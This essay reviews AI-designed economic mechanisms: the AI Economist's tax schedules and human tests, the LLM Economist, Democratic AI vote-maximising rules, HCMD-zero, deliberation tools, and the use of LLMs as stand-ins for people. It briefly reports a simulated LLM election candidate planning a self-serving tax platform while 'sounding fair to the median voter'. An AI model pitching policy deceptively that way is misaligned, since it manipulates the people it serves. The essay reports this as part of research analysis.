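The simulated workers found one way to pay less tax. The most skilled worker learned to alternate between high and low incomes from one tax period to the next instead of earning a steady amount. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming. It involves no false reports, and it works whenever the marginal rate falls as income rises.

Suppose the tax rate is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins and 20 per cent on anything above. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 50 each time, or 100 in total. A worker who earns 200 in one period and nothing in the other pays 50 + 20 = 70. If the two rates are swapped, the steady earner pays 40 and the other still pays 70, so alternating raises the tax bill. This fits the experimental results. Workers shifted income between periods under the AI designer's schedule and under Saez's, which both lower the rate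 over some range of higher incomes, but not under the US schedule, where rates only rise with income.

The workers were shifting income while the AI designer trained, so its scores already include the losses from this behaviour. A formula for a single period cannot account for such shifting. But the designer has learned to withstand only the tricks these workers discovered, in a simulated world with about fifty possible actions.

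### The test with people

Zheng and colleagues also tested the taxes on people in their 2020 paper. They recruited US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and put them in groups of four. Each session had four five-minute games, one under each tax system (none, US federal, Saez and AI) in random order. Participants received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their coins and effort in the game. On average, they earned $11.26 for about half an hour.

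The researchers had to change the game in several ways:

- They disabled trading, because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough.
- Only building cost effort. Moving and collecting were free.
- The screen told participants how many more houses would be worth building in the current tax period.
- They divided all the bracket boundaries by three, because people produced less than the simulated workers and would otherwise have left the upper brackets empty.

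They also replaced the adaptive designer with one fixed schedule. They chose it from designers trained with a weaker push towards randomness, because the more random ones transferred poorly. The schedule, named "Camelback" after its shape, taxes incomes between 39 and 160 coins (before the rescaling) more heavily than the other systems do.

The experiment had 125 games, 57 in a first batch with 58 participants and 68 in a second batch with 57. After seeing signs of lost connections and idle players, the researchers dropped 14 games in which the group produced fewer than 1,000 coins, 6 from the first batch and 8 from the second. This cutoff is awkward because productivity is half of the score being compared, and a tax that made people give up would also produce games below it.

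In the first batch, Camelback did about as well as Saez's formula on equality times productivity, the objective behind the AI schedule. Its only statistically significant lead was over having no taxes, and even that result is less certain than it looks, because the test counted each participant separately although everyone in a game shares the same group score. The second batch kept groups together and used whole groups as the unit of analysis. In that batch, Camelback did significantly better than all three alternatives on a different measure, welfare weighted towards the participants with the fewest coins.

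Some participants also walled off resources with houses or trapped others in corners, which the simulated workers had not done. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the lack of trade encouraged this, since simulated workers could profit from their neighbours by trading.

Camelback did about as well as the best formula available, without retraining or an estimate of elasticity. But the data don't show that it was better at the task it was trained for. The experiment also couldn't test the main explanation for the AI designer's lead in simulation, which was that it accounts for the effects of trade. The published version omits the experiment, and Tacchetti and colleagues, among them Parkes, call the experiment's results "somewhat equivocal" in a footnote.

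### Different schedules under one name

Accounts of the AI Economist disagree about what taxes it recommended, partly because it produced many schedules. The main one in the 2020 paper taxes income above 510 coins at a higher rate than either the US or the Saez schedule, and income between 160 and 510 at lower rates. Camelback came from a separate set of training runs. In the published version, the main four-worker schedule has its highest rates between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. This schedule resembles Camelback more than it does the main 2020 schedule, but it came from a revised simulation and training method, and the paper reports no test of it on people.

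Tacchetti and colleagues describe the rates differently again, as above 50 per cent at every income and up to 80 per cent for lower earners. This is hard to reconcile with the low rates in the published four-worker schedule. They may have been describing a different setting, since Zheng and colleagues trained designers in 12 combinations of map, population and objective. Repeated runs in one setting gave similar schedules, but schedules from different settings typically differed by almost four times as much. Moving the most skilled workers to a different part of the map could reverse which incomes were taxed at the higher rates.

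So the AI Economist does not produce a single tax policy. Its schedule depends on details of the simulated economy that have no obvious counterpart in a real one, and Zheng and colleagues could not explain intuitively why the schedules differ. They have said in each version of the paper that nobody should apply these schedules to a real economy.

### Workers and designer made of prompts

The *LLM Economist* of Karten and colleagues keeps the two levels but replaces the trained networks with language models. Most experiments use 100 workers, all simulated by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Each worker's skill level is drawn from a distribution that matches US census data. Each worker also gets a prompt with a short biography, such as that of a 32-year-old founder who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. Workers then choose how many hours to work, and they do not trade.

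In one version, workers care only about income and effort. In the other, the language model also judges whether each worker would be satisfied with the taxes. The penalty for dissatisfaction is large enough that a mismatch of one tax bracket halves the worker's utility.

The designer is also a language model, and its weights never change. It learns from its prompt, which lists the best schedules so far and the social welfare each achieved. At the start of each tax year, it can move each bracket's rate by up to 20 percentage points. The prompt first encourages it to try varied rates and later to settle on what has worked. In one set of runs, the designer reached 84.9 per cent of the best achievable welfare with both instructions, 77.9 per cent without the instruction to explore, and 63.0 per cent without the instruction to settle.

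The instability of joint learning returns here as a question of timing. A designer that changes the rates before the workers have finished adapting gets a misleading score for the old ones. Karten and colleagues varied the length of the tax year, measured in rounds of worker decisions:

| Rounds per tax year | Welfare, as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
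| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

The workers needed about 120 rounds to settle after a change in tax rates, which explains why making the year longer than 128 rounds brought no further gain. The runs with longer years also had more rounds in total, but the designer had a broadly similar number of chances to change the rates (between 23 and 47), so extra practice is unlikely to account for the improvement.

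The paper's abstract describes the designer's schedules as improvements on Saez solutions, but its experiments point the other way. With seven brackets and workers who can be dissatisfied, the language model's schedule raised welfare by 93 per cent over the US schedule, and a search in the style of Saez raised it by 114 per cent. With three brackets and purely rational workers, the Saez schedule won again. Karten and colleagues do have a case for their method, since both Saez schedules started from the language model's solution and improved on it. On that reading, the language model does the broad search and the formula does the fine adjustment. (The 93 per cent is also specific to this welfare score, which gives poor workers much more weight and includes the invented penalty for dissatisfaction.)

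Workers can also elect the designer. At the end of each tax year, they choose between the current designer and challengers, who publish their reasoning and a proposed tax schedule. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other and held the third's utility about 25 per cent below their own. With 100 workers, the designer changed almost every year, and welfare jumped when a good schedule won and drifted when a bad one did. Karten and colleagues conclude that this turnover can beat a fixed optimal tax when workers want different things.

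Stronger models designed better tax schedules in the same simulation. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 97.8 per cent of the optimum and GPT-4o 98.2 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent for Llama. All three are old by late 2026, so finding a good schedule in a simulation this simple is no longer the difficult part. The experiments involved no human participants, and the simulated workers' skills never change. The whole exercise also depends on a separate question, whether a model prompted with a biography responds to taxes as such a person would.

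### Later systems

Other researchers have changed one part of the design at a time. *TaxAgent* (2025) also pairs a language model that adjusts tax rates with language models that play the taxpayers. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) uses the four-worker gather-and-build economy again, with a designer that cannot see the workers' skills but learns a predictive model of the workers. The economy was as productive as under a designer trained by standard RL, and noticeably more equal.

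*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation designed to resemble a particular real economy. Its simulated households are behavioural clones, networks trained to imitate the recorded choices of real households rather than learn from scratch. They operate inside a conventional economic model fitted to national statistics. The simulated and actual distributions of household consumption overlap by 94.9 per cent, and the model's one-year forecasts of output, consumption and productive capital for 2024 were within 0.8 per cent of the true figures.

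A language model then sets tax policy either directly or after testing candidate policies in the simulated economy. Testing first gave 8.89 per cent higher simulated GDP in 2025 than setting policy directly, and 10.29 per cent higher when the scenario included an epidemic. These figures compare two ways of using a language model, so they don't show how either would perform against an existing policy. They also measure success in a simulation, which clearly favours the method that tests policies there first.

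Cloning brings back the problem Lucas raised, because the simulated households imitate choices people made under past policies. The workers in the AI Economist avoid this problem by relearning their behaviour under each new tax, but they are not trained on data from real households. Mi and colleagues also report that changes in individual working hours were harder to predict than the overall distribution of consumption. Those changes are a large part of what *e* measures in Saez's formula.

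## Choosing what the designer should maximise

RegretNet maximises revenue and the AI Economist maximises equality times productivity because their builders chose those objectives. Training improved each system's score but could not show whether that score was the right thing to maximise. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) argues that efficiency and fairness often conflict and that optimisation alone cannot determine the right balance. Somebody has to choose that balance, and different choices benefit different people.

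A designer that maximises revenue counts only the money that reaches whoever runs the mechanism, so it can favour a reserve price even when the bidders lose more than the seller gains. A designer that maximises participants' total realised income values a coin the same whoever holds it. A social welfare function can give some people's coins more weight, but someone has to choose the weights, such as *G* in Saez's tax formula. A designer can also maximise the participants' votes, which requires no definition of a good outcome, though its builders still decide who votes, on what, and how to count the votes.

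### One fund, three ways to divide it

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried having the designer maximise votes. In their game, four players receive coins at the start of each of ten rounds, and each privately decides how many to put into a common fund. The fund is multiplied by 1.6, and a rule divides it among the four. The rich player always receives 10 coins. The other three all receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 depending on the group.

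Suppose the players receive 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and put in 5, 2, 2 and 2. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6. Koster and colleagues compare three standard ways to divide it:

- The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share.
- The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in.
- The liberal egalitarian rule pays in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that players put in. The fractions here are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, so the rich player gets one seventh of the fund and each poor player gets two sevenths.

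| Rule | Paid to the rich player | Paid to each poor player | Rich player's total | Each poor player's total | Rich player's total if she gives nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Libertarian | 8 | 3.2 | 13 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 10 |

With these contributions, total income is 22.6 coins under every rule, so a designer maximising income, or revenue from a fixed percentage of the fund, would have no reason to prefer one rule. Equality times productivity separates the rules. If the rich player ends with *a* coins and each poor player with *b*, the total is *a* + 3*b* and equality is 1 − (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + 3*b*), so the score is 4*b*. This score ranks the liberal egalitarian rule first and the libertarian rule last, and does not depend on how much more the rich player has than a poor player. Self-interested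 votes would give the same ranking, because three of the four players are poor.

The comparison changes once the players respond to the rules. Under the strict egalitarian rule, a coin put into the fund returns only 0.4 to the giver, so selfish players give nothing. Under the libertarian rule it returns 1.6, so they give everything, and the rich player ends with 16 coins and each poor player with 3.2. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poor players still gain by giving, but the rich player does better by keeping her 10 coins. Compared with the libertarian rule, this more generous rule leaves the rich player 6 coins worse off and each poor player with the same 3.2.

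People moved in these directions, though less sharply. In an experiment with 756 players, contributions fell over the ten rounds under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poor players quickly learned to give, while the rich player's contributions stayed flat. The rich player also gave less when the others were poorer.

### Training a network to win votes

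Koster and colleagues did not want to write their own view of fairness into the objective, so they trained a neural network to win votes. They call the method Democratic AI. It works as follows:

1. Collect about 4,000 records of people playing the game under various rules.
2. Train behavioural clones on them. Each clone sees what everyone received, gave and got back, remembers earlier rounds, and predicts how many coins its player will give next.
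3. Give the clones a formula for voting. A clone's chance of voting for rule A over rule B is 1/(1 + e^(−1.4*d*)), where *d* is the player's total payout from the fund under A minus that under B, divided by the coins the player receives each round.
4. Let the network divide the fund in simulated games. In each round it sees what the four players received and gave, and it outputs their shares. It has no memory and treats every seat alike.
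5. Play 512 games under the network's rule and 512 under a rival rule, add up the 2,048 expected votes, and adjust the network to win more. Repeat this 10,000 times.
6. Test the rule on new people, add their games to the data and start again.

The voting formula matters because the network maximised it. One extra coin sways a poor player who receives 2 per round as much as five extra coins sway the rich player. Koster and colleagues had good reason to use the formula, since payout relative to endowment was the best predictor of real votes in pilot games. But it meant that poor players' votes took fewer coins to win, and there were also more poor players. The formula also leaves out the coins a player keeps. A clone that puts in 10 coins and gets 8 back is more likely to vote for the rule than one that keeps all 10, although it ends up with less.

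To choose a strong rival for training, the researchers defined a family of rules with two adjustable settings. One sets whether payouts depend on the number of coins a player gives or on the fraction of their coins. The other sets how much payouts depend on the player's own contribution versus the other players'. All three standard rules belong to this family. When the clones voted on pairs of rules from the family, the liberal egalitarian rule beat every other. The votes contained no cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, so the choice of rival was clear.

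### How people voted

In the main experiments, participants first played ten rounds with equal shares, then ten under each of two rules in random order. They knew the rules only as "referee A" and "referee B" and had to infer from the payouts how each one worked. They then voted on which rule would govern four final rounds. Each rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference. A session took 20 to 30 minutes and paid up to £8, depending partly on coins earned.

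| Opponent | Share of votes for the AI rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| AI rule trained on rational players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

These figures come from the text of the published article. The preprint and the article's own chart differ from it in places, but the winners are the same. For the contest with human referees, the preprint gives 63.3 per cent, and the chart shows 138 votes out of 219, or 63.0 per cent. For the libertarian contest, the text gives 740 voters and the chart gives 716, which would raise the AI rule's share to 62.8 per cent.

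The narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule depended on how unequal the players were. The AI rule won 64.5 per cent of the vote when everyone received 10 coins and 54.5 per cent under moderate inequality. In the two most unequal conditions, where the poor players received 2 or 4 coins, it won 47.4 per cent, with no reliable difference between the two rules. When one player received 10 coins and the other three received 2 each, its share was 46 per cent in the published chart, whereas the clones had predicted a slight win with 51.3 per cent.

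For the fourth contest, Koster and colleagues trained another network on the same objective but replaced the clones with "rational" players, which adjust their contributions after each round to raise their own earnings. With unequal endowments, this second network learned to neglect the rich player and pay mainly the three poor ones. When people played under this rule, the rich players soon stopped contributing, and the poor players lost out too, even though the rule seemed to favour three of the four voters. With equal endowments, the two AI rules were about equally popular. The rule that results from maximising votes therefore depends partly on which players are simulated.

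The human referees were 61 people who had already played the game. They trained for up to an hour by dividing funds among simulated players, and earned £2 for each vote they won. Compared with the AI rule, they were less willing to give the rich player a small share, and they rewarded poor players too little for giving most of what they had. They had far less practice than the network, a few games compared with about five million, but they could remember what each player had done in earlier rounds. Koster and colleagues also argue that a lifetime of dealing with fair and unfair treatment makes people strong competitors.

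### The rule the network found

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the network's rule rewards players for the fraction of their coins that they give, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half of their coins. A rich player who contributes 2 of her 10 coins can therefore expect to lose them, while a poor player who contributes 2 coins may have given everything and so earns a large share. This gives the rich player a reason to contribute that the liberal egalitarian rule does not provide. Koster and colleagues report that the AI rule achieved a favourable balance between total income and equality, although neither was part of its objective.

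When all players start with the same amount, the libertarian rule already makes giving everything the best choice for each of them. The network still beat it by paying generous players more than their contributions had earned. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original experiment, suggest that this helped participants learn faster that giving pays. If so, the advantage should shrink once people know the game well, and a vote after ten rounds would not show that.

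### Who loses when votes are the objective

A designer that maximises votes can gain by serving a majority at a minority's expense, a problem that political theorists call the tyranny of the majority. In these experiments, the votes split between rich and poor players. When the poor players received 4 coins each, 92 of 108 of them preferred the AI rule to the libertarian one, but only 4 of 36 rich players did, according to the charts that Koster and colleagues published. When the rich player received 10 coins and the three poor players 2 each, about 61 per cent of rich players preferred the AI rule to the liberal egalitarian one, but only 41 per cent of poor players did, so the network had not simply found whatever the poor majority liked best.

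Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger but consider it less acute here, because they made the rich players the minority, as in most real income distributions. That reply works only when the worse-off are the majority, and the experiments never tested a poor minority. Suppose three players receive 10 coins, one receives 2, and everyone contributes everything. The libertarian rule pays 16 to each rich player and 3.2 to the poor one, while the liberal egalitarian rule pays everyone 12.8. Three of the four players would gain from the libertarian rule, and training a network to win votes would push it to favour them.

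The rich player's share of the coins also protected her. When the players have 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, she controls 10 of the 16 that could go into the fund, so a rule that takes too much from her leaves little to divide. The network trained on rational players failed for this reason. Many minorities lack this protection, and a minority whose contribution nobody needs can rely only on its votes.

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) proves that, in its model, averaging people's stated preferences instead of counting votes still gives a minority less than its proportional share of influence, even if everyone reports honestly. If people report strategically, the majority gets its way entirely whenever an equilibrium exists. Letting one randomly drawn ballot decide gives each group proportional influence. Koster and colleagues used much the same lottery to choose the rule for the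 final four rounds, but they trained the network to maximise the total number of votes, so the minority's proportional chance of winning had no effect on training.

As a remedy, Koster and colleagues mention adding protections for minorities to the objective, like those in laws and constitutions. Gabriel offers one basis for these protections in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, where he draws on the philosopher John Rawls to argue that AI systems which help run society's basic institutions must support citizens' rights and give particular attention to the worst-off. A designer could turn this into a minimum income that no rule may push anyone below. But somebody would then have to decide whom to protect and how much, and the main attraction of using votes was that they avoided that kind of decision.

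### What a vote after ten rounds measures

The voters were people in the UK and the US who do small paid tasks online. The researchers assigned wealth at random, so it did not reflect players' effort or past choices. Opinions about redistribution often depend on how people came to be rich or poor, and the votes are not evidence of what people would prefer if effort and choices had determined wealth. Each player also received the same amount every round regardless of earlier earnings, so a rule could not make anyone richer or poorer over time. Tacchetti and colleagues accept that researchers using such methods must decide whose preferences to sample, and they suggest carefully chosen stakeholders or better ways of selecting representatives.

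Participants' reasons for voting also limit what the objective can be taken to measure. After the vote, they answered seven questions about the two referees, including which was fairer and which would leave everyone better off. Which referee they expected to earn them more money predicted their vote far better than any other answer. The answers about fairness also predicted votes, so Koster and colleagues describe voting as mostly but not exclusively self-interested. A network that maximises these votes is therefore mainly adding up private interests, with one vote per person.

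Counting votes also ignores how much each person gains or loses. If everyone voted for their own income, a rule that takes 9 coins from the rich player, gives 1 to each of the three poor players and wastes the other 6 would win by three votes to one. Maximising total income would rule this out, but it would allow a rule that takes 1 coin from each poor player and gives the rich player 4. A designer could combine the two objectives, for example by maximising votes among rules that waste nothing.

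One advantage of the experiment over ordinary elections is that people voted on rules they had experienced rather than on promises. In the simulated elections that Karten and colleagues ran among language models, one candidate planned a tax platform that would protect its own investments while "sounding fair to the median voter". Such a pitch would not have helped the network win votes, because participants saw only what it paid them.

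But the participants could only choose between two rules. Suppose one of them wanted to pay back everyone's contribution first and then divide the growth equally among the poor players. In the round worked out above, the rich player would get her 5 coins back and each poor player would get 4.2, so nobody would lose by contributing. Training could have produced such a rule, but no participant could propose it. Koster and colleagues present the choice of rival rules as one way for people to keep control, but the researchers made that choice, not the players. In a later method, HCMD-zero, the network competes against its own earlier rules, so nobody has to choose a rival. Tacchetti and colleagues call training on votes "only a limited version of democracy", because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representatives.

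### Asking the people affected what should count

Another approach is to ask people, before building the system, which considerations should matter. Lee and colleagues spent a year doing this with 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations that need it. Someone has to decide which organisation gets each donation, and sending food where the need is greatest can mean a longer drive. The researchers worked with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff, who all have different interests in that decision.

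Each participant built a computer model of how they thought donations should be allocated. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives each option points for its place in each ranking. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place none. Suppose three models rank the recipients A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A majority puts A first, but B wins by 7 points to 6 because nobody ranks it last. The rule can therefore favour a compromise over the majority's first choice. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies, so a participant may gain by misstating a ranking.

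The system recommends a recipient and explains why, and the charity's staff decide. When tested on records of past donations, it distributed food more equally than the human dispatchers had, and no less efficiently. Participants said they trusted the result and that their models represented their beliefs. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's managers had been deciding. These results are better evidence of a usable objective than a vote in a laboratory game, because the participants knew the work and had a stake in it. But the system chooses among recipients and does not have to predict how they will change their behaviour in response, which is the hardest part of designing taxes or dividing a common fund. Lee and colleagues also found that the method used to build a model may influence the beliefs it is supposed to record.

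Researchers have used kidney allocation to test whether such beliefs are stable enough to guide a design. They show people pairs of patients, ask who should get the kidney, and fit a model to the answers. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) put repeated comparisons to the same people in ten sessions and found that their answers were unstable. A model fitted to one day's answers might therefore recommend a different patient from a model fitted to the next day's. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) gathered preferences over two weeks and found that a separate model for each person predicted answers better than one model for a whole group. This supports Lee and colleagues' decision to give every participant their own model, but even with accurate models, designers must decide how to combine them when they disagree.

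*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews with members of the public about who should receive a kidney. The variety of their moral perspectives led the researchers to question how well AI can simulate such judgments. If someone is still working out what they think, a model of their answers so far may precisely describe an opinion they do not really hold.

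### Deliberation before the count

A changed answer is a source of error for a method that fits a model to people's answers, but it can be a sign of success in deliberation. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes deliberation from merely adding up preferences because people who deliberate reflect, justify their views to one another, and may change their minds. The paper proposes that AI support this process without replacing human judgment.

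*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes how software can organise deliberation. Participants contribute ideas and respond to one another's. The software summarises the responses for the group, which prompts new ideas, and the cycle repeats for a fixed time. The organisers may supply some ideas at the start, but participants can keep adding options. With this process, a player in the investment game could have proposed paying everyone back first, and the others could have said what was wrong with that idea.

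*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) applies a related idea to shared budgets. In its method, which was designed with participants, people choose projects both as individual voters and as members of groups that discuss and evaluate them. The discussions influenced the individual votes by giving people cues about which projects mattered. This can improve the votes if the discussion supplies information or reasons, but it also gives influence to whoever organises the groups. The study found that the structure of the group work strongly affected the groups' judgments, and it recommends small groups with clear roles and time to prepare. It also suggests that language models could help by answering questions such as which proposals are the most affordable.

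Cost has been the main obstacle to using deliberation widely. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports that an in-person assembly often has room for only 100 to 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The paper presents an online system intended to let many more people take part while still helping them understand views they disagree with. The system was judged partly by whether participants considered the process fair, which a designer trained only on final votes would have no data on.

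Even when a group agrees on a goal in words, the goal must still be translated into numbers that an optimiser can use. A group might agree that "nobody should lose by contributing", which translates easily into a constraint that each player's payout must be at least what they put in. "The rich should pay their fair share" is harder to translate because it could mean an equal number of coins, an equal fraction of their coins or an equal sacrifice, and each reading produces a different rule. Lee and colleagues note that people who fully agree on a principle tend to disagree about the measures and thresholds that put it into practice. Participants therefore need to see and approve the formula, preferably with worked examples of who would gain and lose under it.

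## Predicting how people will respond to untried rules

Even when everyone has approved the objective, a designer must predict how people will behave under new rules to find ones that score well on it, but recorded behaviour comes only from rules that somebody has already tried. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a general paradox: a designer needs a good model of people to learn a good mechanism, but needs data from people under that mechanism to train the model. The clones used in Democratic AI had this weakness because they imitated people playing under the rules that the network was supposed to improve on.

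### The Lucas critique

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. It arises because people act partly on what they expect the rules to be. It also affects estimates of how people respond to taxes. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas applies the critique to a tax credit for firms that buy equipment.

Suppose a machine costs 100 and loses 15 per cent of its value in a year, and borrowing costs 14 per cent. A firm that borrows to buy the machine and sells it after a year pays 114 − 85 = 29 for the year. The government then starts refunding 10 per cent of the price of equipment.

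- If firms expect the credit to last, next year's buyers will also get it, so the used machine sells for only 76.5. The year's use costs 102.6 − 76.5 = 26.1, a saving of 2.9.
- If firms expect the credit to end after this year, the used machine sells for 85 as before. The year's use costs 102.6 − 85 = 17.6, a saving of 11.4.

The same refund saves a firm almost four times as much if it is temporary. In Lucas's model, investment rises in proportion to the saving, so an economist who had measured the response to lasting credits would predict about a quarter of the true response to this one. (Lucas arrives at a ratio of about 4.5 for one-year credits that return every few years, because firms also hold back purchases while they wait for the next one.)

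The economist's model could have forecast investment accurately for years before the change. Lucas therefore argued that forecasting well is no evidence that a model can compare policies. He thought people's responses become predictable when a policy is a settled rule that they understand, because they and the forecaster then expect the same things. Participants in the Democratic AI experiments had to infer the rule from their payouts, so they might behave differently if someone told them what it was.

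### Copying what people do or inferring what they want

A designer can model people by imitating their recorded behaviour, as a behavioural clone does. Alternatively, it can infer from the records what people want and assume that they will pursue it under any rules.

The second approach is clearly better when the rules change. Suppose Ada has only ever bid in second-price auctions, where she bids her true value of 10. If the seller switches to an auction where the winner pays her own bid, a clone of Ada still bids 10. A model that has inferred her value and assumes she wants to gain from the purchase predicts that she will bid 5, given the beliefs in the earlier example.

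Imitation also misses jumps from one equilibrium to another. Tacchetti and colleagues mention telephones, which spread suddenly once enough people had one. For example, three people in a group of ten might own a telephone whatever it costs, while for the other seven it is worth 1 coin for each other owner. At prices of 6, 5 and 4, the seven don't buy, because three owners make a telephone worth only 3 coins to them. A clone trained on these prices has data only on cases with three owners, which give no basis for predicting more at a price of 2. But at that price a telephone costs less than it is worth to the seven, so they all buy one.

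A model of what people want would predict this jump. But at a price of 4, three owners is an equilibrium and so is ten, because a telephone with nine other owners is worth 9. Knowing everyone's preferences isn't enough to predict which of the two will happen.

Preferences can also be impossible to infer because people never faced the choices that would reveal them. In the investment game, for example, selfish and generous players both give everything under the libertarian rule. Under equal shares, a selfish player would stop giving and a generous one might not, but records from the libertarian game can't distinguish them. People may also pursue their interests badly or slowly. Clones reproduce some of these habits, which may be why the Democratic AI network trained on clones won more votes than the one trained on rational players.

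### HCMD-zero: collecting new data as the rules change

One way out of the circle is to change the rules a little at a time and collect new data after each change. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, did this with the same investment game:

1. Start with an untrained network that divides the fund more or less at random.
2. Recruit new groups of four. Each group plays two ten-round games under the current rule, and each player votes for the game they preferred.
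3. Train clones on all the data collected so far, with one network to predict contributions and another to predict votes.
4. Let the rule compete with a copy of itself for the clones' votes, and adjust it 2,000 times to win more.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new rule, and stop when new versions no longer win noticeably more simulated votes than earlier ones.

Two games under the same rule produce different payouts because people play differently each time, so asking people to choose between the games shows which payouts they like. The researchers therefore needed neither a rival rule nor the voting formula they had written for Democratic AI.

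The process converged after seven cycles with 1,656 participants and cost about $40,000. It used about a quarter as many games as Democratic AI and reached a similar rule. Because the two methods started from different points, the similarity is some evidence that the rule suits the game and does not merely reflect the researchers' choice of rivals.

In a final test with new participants, the rule won 54.3 per cent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. Balaguer and colleagues report a p-value just under 0.06, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The rule matched its opponent on contributions and on the balance between total income and equality. Tacchetti and colleagues later described it as more popular than strong baselines designed by people, but the test compared it with only one such baseline.

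The data also show that players' behaviour drifted from cycle to cycle as the rules changed. On the fourth cycle's games, clones trained on the first two cycles had 23.3 per cent more prediction error than clones trained on all four, and clones trained on the first three had 13.8 per cent more. Some of this gap has other causes, since the later clones had more training data, and those trained on all four cycles also used larger networks and their training data included the games being predicted.

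Large changes to the network between cycles require the clones to predict behaviour under rules far from any they have seen, while small changes mean the designer needs more cycles and more participants. The method also requires real people to live under unfinished rules, the first of which is almost random. This is harmless in a game about a few coins but not in a tax system, and Balaguer and colleagues say their method is viable only where such exploration is safe.

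### The Good Shepherd: training a rule on how people learn

The same group tried modelling how participants learn, without recordings of what they do. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, simulated players who start with random contributions and adjust them in small steps to raise their own income. Let *ρ* be the fraction of her coins that a player gives, *e* the number of coins she has, and *s* the number that come back to her for each coin she gives. After each round she moves to:

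new *ρ* = *ρ* + *γ* × *e*(*s* − 1)

Here *γ* sets how fast she learns. Equal sharing returns 0.4 per coin, so with *e* at 1 and *γ* at 0.1 (the paper's value), *ρ* falls by 0.06 each round. If the rule returns 1.6 per coin, *ρ* rises by 0.06.

The designer's objective here is total income, which depends only on how much people contribute. The Good Shepherd calculates how a small change in the rule would alter each step of the players' learning, and from that the total income over ten steps. This is called differentiating through participants' learning. In the example, raising *s* by 0.1 raises the next *ρ* by 0.01, and each extra coin in the fund adds 0.6 coins to the total. A designer that cannot calculate these effects can try many slightly altered rules, let simulated players learn under each, and move towards the ones that worked.

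Balaguer and colleagues trained the rule without human data, then tested it on 236 groups of four people with endowments in the ratio 1.0:0.5:0.4:0.3. Each group played first under equal sharing and then under two other rules, chosen from the trained rule and the alternatives. The trained rule produced higher average income than the alternatives, in simulation and with people.

The number of groups makes the human result look stronger than it is. When players dropped out, the software replaced their moves with random ones, which made up 39 per cent of all responses. The researchers later removed these from the analysis, but the remaining players had still been reacting to them, and people may have been more likely to drop out under some rules than others. There was also little room to improve on the libertarian rule, one of the alternatives, because it already gives self-interested players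 a reason to contribute everything. The trained rule's advantage over it must therefore come mostly from getting people to contribute sooner.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Language models have learned from a huge amount of writing about how people behave, so they might predict responses to rules that no dataset covers. *LLM Economist* relied on this assumption when it prompted models with workers' biographies. The best test of it uses experiments whose results researchers already know.

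Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 US survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They asked GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample of Americans would, then compared its answers between the conditions of each experiment. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the actual ones, at 0.85 in the working-paper version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and it did well even on studies that were still unpublished when its training data ended. In 15 much larger studies, with 606 effects, the correlation was lower but comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

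GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the size of effects, an error that does not lower a correlation. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed 156 of the archive's comparisons. GPT-4's squared error was only 10 per cent lower than the error from always predicting no effect. Scaling its predictions by a factor estimated from the other experiments increased this advantage to 66 per cent. The predictions therefore contained a good deal of information about which treatments work better, but a designer who used them without rescaling would have learned much less.

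Survey answers are also easier to predict than behaviour that demands something of people. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, simulated two field trials of ways to promote COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in Ghana. Some treatments were cash payments, the usual tool of mechanism designers. In the Swedish data they held back for testing, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models they had trained on related trials and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

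Training the models on a fifth of the trial's own participants brought their predicted vaccination rates close to the true ones, but the models did not learn how payments change those rates. They put the effect of the payment at 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points, near the 1.6 that happened to appear in that fifth of the sample. Across all five Swedish treatments, their errors were no smaller than if they had predicted no effect.

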